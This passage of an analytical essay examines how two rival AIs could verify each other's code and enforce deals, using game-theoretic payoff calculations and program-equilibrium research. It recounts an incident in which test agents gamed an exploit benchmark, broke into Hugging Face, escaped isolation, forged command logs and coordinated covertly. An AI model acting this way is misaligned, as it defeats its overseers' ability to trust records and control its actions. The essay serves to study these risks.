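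W matters when the agreement depends on its judgement. Suppose that A and B want W to decide who gets the fund if they have a dispute. If they can show each other all the evidence, each can run W on its own computer, with the same input and the exact reproducibility described earlier, and sign only the order that W outputs. They then don't need secure two-party computation. If A uses M instead, B won't add its half of the signature to M's order. B relies on its own computer, so it doesn't have to inspect A's. This arrangement requires running W twice, and neither party can give W any information that it wants to keep from the other.

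B could also use its veto to demand a larger share, by refusing to sign anything until A agreed. To guard against this, before they put money into the fund, A and B can sign an order that will return each party's contribution after a later date. Like Dai's fallback rule, the order ensures that neither loses its contribution if the other stops cooperating, although the money is stuck until that date.

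However, someone has to honour the signatures. If a bank holds the fund, the bank is a trusted third party that A might bribe or break into. A blockchain divides that trust among many computers, and A would have to corrupt a large number of them.

Split keys also protect only what a key controls. They could stop A from selling shares or moving money, and with suitable locks they might stop it from starting a machine. But A could still use what it knows, persuade people to help it, or attack B with a computer outside the agreement.

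## Whether two distrustful AIs could rely on these checks

B needs enough evidence about A to make cooperating a better choice than refusing, which can fall short of certainty. A needs to expect that a swap would probably fail. How much evidence that takes depends on what each could gain or lose.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

When two players each submit a program that reads the other's code before moving, the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

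In Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the simplest program that makes cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because the other program would then defect. But the two programs must match exactly, so an extra space in one would make both defect.

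DUPOC is less fragile because it looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, however the opponent's code is written. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if they are allowed to consider long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues also define a mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect, although each cooperates by default.

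Oesterheld wondered for which real programs such proofs would be possible. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought of the proofs as a model of a looser situation in which two parties have good beliefs about each other. B's most basic belief would be that A runs the code it disclosed, and the theory assumes that A does.

### How reliable a check has to be

Suppose A and B play a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

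| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A has disclosed W, which cooperates if it can tell that B will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Either A really runs W, or it runs M, which always defects. Let q be the probability, in B's view, that A runs W. B can't take advantage of the real W, because W would respond to B's defection by defecting too. So B expects:

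```
if B cooperates:   3 × q  +  0 × (1 - q)  =  3q
if B defects:      1 × q  +  1 × (1 - q)  =  1
```

B does better by cooperating if q is above 1/3. This threshold is low because B loses only 1 point by trusting a cheat but gains 2 by trusting an honest A.

A's calculation depends on d, the probability that B would catch a swap before B's cooperation takes effect. If B catches it in time, B defects and A gets 1.

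```
if A runs W:   3
if A runs M:   5 × (1 - d)  +  1 × d  =  5 - 4d
```

Honesty pays if d is above 1/2. If a successful cheat earned T instead of 5, honesty would pay only if d were above (T − 3)/(T − 1):

| Reward for cheating | Chance of being caught needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 77.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9998% |

A larger reward for A may also mean a larger loss for B. If B ended up with −1,000 instead of 0 when cheated, it should cooperate only if q were above 1001/1003, also about 99.8%. In the thread *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, O O argued that an AI that trusts the wrong rival might be eliminated, so its possible loss has no limit. As the loss grows, the required q approaches 100%, so no imperfect check is good enough when the loss is unlimited. B's best protection is to avoid deals that expose it to such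 a loss. For example, it could split a large deal into steps small enough that cheating on any one of them earns little.

In practice d is hard to estimate, because A chooses how to cheat. If B's checks catch 99% of false outputs but can't detect a script that holds a copy of the key, A will use the script, and d is zero. B therefore has to judge its checks by the easiest way around them. Deterrence also depends on A's own estimate of d. If A has found a flaw that B doesn't know about, a check that B considers excellent won't deter A.

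For this reason, B may doubt A's honesty even when honesty should benefit A. Suppose B thinks that only 10 in 100 AIs in A's position would be honest. If all 10 pass the check and more than 20 of the 90 cheats also pass, an AI that passes has less than a 1/3 chance of being honest. To keep that chance at 1/3 or higher, B's check must catch at least 78% of cheats.

False alarms slightly raise the minimum d. If the check wrongly flags an honest A 10% of the time, A's average payoff from honesty falls from 3 to 2.8, and d has to be above 55%.

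Catching A after the event helps only if B can still punish it. Suppose A would gain 1,000 by cheating, with a 1% chance of being caught later and losing a deposit. The deposit would have to be worth more than 100,000 for A to expect a loss from cheating. A trusted third party would normally have to hold the deposit and decide whether A had cheated.

### Cooperation under partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues studied cases between complete ignorance of the other side's code and full access to it. In their model, a program receives a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. The transparency level measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent the list removes, from 0, where the list is the same for every opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

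Each program also has a level of caution, the probability it requires before it cooperates. Suppose a DUPOC with caution 0.8 learns that its opponent has a 50% chance of being another DUPOC, a 35% chance of being a program that always cooperates, and a 15% chance of being one that always defects. It would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 85%, so it cooperates. If the opponent turns out to be the defector, DUPOC loses, which could never happen if it had read the opponent's code.

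Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial evidence about an opponent's program can fail to support cooperation. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that takes whatever action the player prefers, without changing the list its opponent receives. If players don't randomise their choice of program, the game then has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both defect. In the paper's example, a player whose opponent sees only its behaviour on test inputs can change what it does on all other inputs. Likewise, B could learn a great deal about A and still have no reason to cooperate if A could swap W for M without changing anything B sees.

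Duclaux and colleagues tested eight small programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A program scored 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperated, 0 if both defected and −1 for cooperating against a defector. They tried 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. One version made programs with similar behavior hard to tell apart, and another did the same for programs with similar code. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common.

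Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when the evidence came from behaviour and 0.07 when it came from code. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated fully only at full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended up defecting, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

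Some of these results depend on one answer to an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, populations still cooperated at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

B can't learn from these experiments how much evidence it needs about a real model. The programs choose among eight known possibilities, but B couldn't list every model that A might run. The evidence is also always reliable, because a fixed rule produces each list from the program that is playing. A program can resemble another, but it can't forge a log or tamper with the list. The study therefore shows how much reliable evidence would help two players, but not how they could get it.

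The temptation to cheat was also mild. With these payoffs, the calculation in the previous section gives a threshold of 1/3 for both q and d, and the experiments never raised the reward to anywhere close to 1,000. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect their toy programs to large neural networks. They also worry that AIs might cooperate against the people overseeing them, in which case people might want to limit what the AIs can learn about each other.

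### Whether enforcement is the easy part

Some people expect verification to be a minor problem in deals between advanced AIs. They think bargaining, which settles what each side gets, is very hard, but enforcement, which stops the sides from cheating afterwards, is easy. Conflict wastes resources, so two rational AIs would both gain from finding a way to enforce a peaceful agreement, and on this view they would find one.

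A shared interest in a method doesn't guarantee that one exists. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states can go to war because they have private information or because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Both problems could arise between A and B. Suppose A has a secret weapon and demands a larger share. B asks for proof, but showing the weapon might make it useless. B could promise A a larger share if an inspection confirmed the weapon, but A would first have to hint that it had one, and B's promise would need to be enforced.

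The payoff table also leaves out the harm from revealing secrets during an inspection. If that harm to A would exceed 2 points, A would do better to refuse to open its machine to B and accept 1 point from mutual defection.

Others take the opposite view, that rivals would never stop suspecting each other because an advanced AI could fake any code it discloses. A file proves nothing by itself, but a fake one is of little use to A if B reruns every order on W before adding its half of the signature. What A can fake depends on which actions B can check or block.

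O O thought joint construction only moves the problem. The commenter who disagreed suggested adding to each option in the payoff table the probability that the other side detects it in time, and expected construction on neutral ground to come out ahead. Nobody in the thread worked through an example. Suppose B would catch 40% of swaps by inspecting A's server and 90% by watching the construction of a new machine. A would earn an average of 3.4 by cheating in the first case and 1.4 in the second, compared with 3 for honesty. So the two methods can lead A to different decisions even if they raise the same problem. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

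O O also doubted that B could understand A's motives without simulating A completely, which would require far more computing power than A has. As evidence that there is no shortcut, O O pointed out that GPT-4 had confidently explained only a tiny fraction of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Max H thought AIs of roughly equal power could probably solve the problem if they had something to gain from each other.

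This dispute is about both whether A runs W and whether W would cooperate. To check which weights produced an output, B needs only enough hardware to run W. But to know whether W would defect in a situation B hasn't tried, B might need to understand W far better than anyone understands such models today. The q in B's calculation has to account for both uncertainties. If B is 99.9% sure that A runs W but only 90% sure that W would cooperate, q is about 90%. That is more than enough when B can lose only a point or so, but far too low when it can lose 1,000.

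Another proposal would let A and B keep their weights private. Each would write a small negotiating program and submit it to an "arena", which would run both programs together and reveal only the result. If that result controlled the fund, B wouldn't need to know which weights A runs. But someone has to run the arena. A and B could do this jointly through secure two-party computation, which is very slow for a language model but might be practical for a short program.

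### The people who own the hardware

Today, people own AI systems' processors, run the data centres and decide which weights to load. The chip maker and the data centre's operator are therefore already third parties to any deal between A and B, whether or not the AIs trust them. The discussion so far has left these parties out.

An owner can also end a deal by switching off one of the AIs, so for today's systems the persistence claim is really a claim about what the owner will do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how this happened. OpenAI told METR's investigators that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model that most of the agents ran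 on. If that model had promised another AI anything about August, it could not have kept the promise.

An AI may not know which weights it is running. A language model can't read its own weights unless someone gives it access to the file, and it would still have to check that the file is the one running. If A says "I run W", it may be honestly repeating something false its owner told it.

Owners can make verification easier, too. Two companies whose agents do business with each other can sign a contract, let an auditor into their data centres and go to court if something goes wrong. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. METR estimates that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages in its main source. A rival would have struggled to assemble such records without OpenAI's help. But the AIs couldn't use this route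 for a deal their owners would forbid.

*Scaling Trust* sets out a plan by ARIA, a British research funding agency, to build tools that would let AI agents negotiate safely on people's behalf. ARIA considers secure hardware practical now but says it offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. It would use the hardware for low-stakes tasks, and cryptography for high-stakes tasks that need little computation or can tolerate a lot of extra work.

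The payoff calculation supports that division, but secure hardware doesn't catch a fixed share of swaps. An attack such as TEE.fail may work nearly every time for someone with the skill and equipment, so B depends on the attack being expensive. A then does better by being honest only if the attack costs more than the extra A would gain by cheating. The equipment for TEE.fail was cheap. The skill and time are harder to price, but A could spread the cost over many deals by reusing an extracted key.

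### When one AI is better at breaking the checks

The Hugging Face incident also gives some idea of how well current agents can attack the systems around them. OpenAI had given the agents involved tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

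Within hours, agents given impossible tasks had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to falsify the records or tamper with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared. Their belief in the check discouraged the simplest form of cheating, but also led them to spend days trying to defeat it.

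On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server reveal unrelated data. By the afternoon, another was running its own code on the company's servers. Agents also learned to break out of their isolated environment and replace part of the system that carried out their commands. Their records could then show one command when they had run another.

METR found false entries of this kind in at least 96 of the records, about 7%. All of them were small tests, and setting up the trick left visible traces. METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier records. But METR used a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the records, and it missed some false entries, including some by the agent that had started the group's main message board. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its investigators.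 B would face the same doubt if it inspected A using a model closely related to A's.

The incident shows that B shouldn't rely on ordinary logs from a machine that A can attack. It doesn't show that such agents could forge a cryptographic proof or defeat an enclosure that erases its keys, nor does it show how much better one model is than another at this kind of attack.

Suppose instead that A is much better at cheating undetected. B would catch 20% of A's swaps, while A would catch 90% of B's. With the original payoffs, A would earn 4.2 on average by cheating and 3 by being honest. B can work this out, so it refuses to cooperate, and both get 1. A's skill at cheating therefore leaves it with 2 points fewer than it would have earned from cooperation.

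A could get around this by moving first. It would check B's program, make an irreversible contribution, and then let B's program respond. Only A would need a reliable check, because B would see A's contribution before acting and so wouldn't need to know what weights A runs. But B would have to show its code to a rival that is very good at finding flaws.

Having A move first doesn't work for the agreement about the fund, because A can't finish leaving the money alone before B starts. In that agreement, the weaker AI is safer holding half of a split key, provided A can't steal that half.

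### Cooperation without verified weights

The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated without inspecting one another's weights. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main message board consisted of folder names in a shared store of software packages, and a folder name doesn't prove which model wrote it.

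Even so, agents accepted work from one another. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. Duclaux and colleagues mention the incident as a puzzle for game theory, since some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

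Several facts make it less puzzling. The agents all wanted a general way to fool the scorer. About 95% of them were copies of one unreleased model, and a researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Many volunteers also thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag in a way they expected the scorer to punish. One recruiter told an agent this when urging it to take a risk. Those agents sacrificed little by helping the group, so they weren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

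The agents could also check a claim without checking who made it. Hundreds of them joined the attack after a second agent repeated the method for getting data out of Hugging Face and posted the result. A and B could likewise check a mathematical proof or a working program, because its value doesn't depend on which weights produced it, but they couldn't check a promise about the future this way.

Agents sometimes got into conflicts over shared work. A reader's comment on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes a case in which one agent judged another's activity malicious and refused to take part. The incident as a whole is good evidence that near-copies with a common aim can work together without verification, but we can infer little from it about rivals who both want the same fund.

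Rivals can sometimes cooperate without inspection if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let r be the chance that any round is followed by another. If A defects, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. A does better by cooperating if r is above 1/2. The formula is the same as for d, so if A could gain 1,000 by defecting once, r would have to be above 99.8%.

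This works even if B knows nothing about A's weights, because B only has to see what A did in the previous round. But the agreement about the fund ends on a set date, and if A and B have no further business after that, the threat of losing future cooperation won't stop A from cheating at the end.
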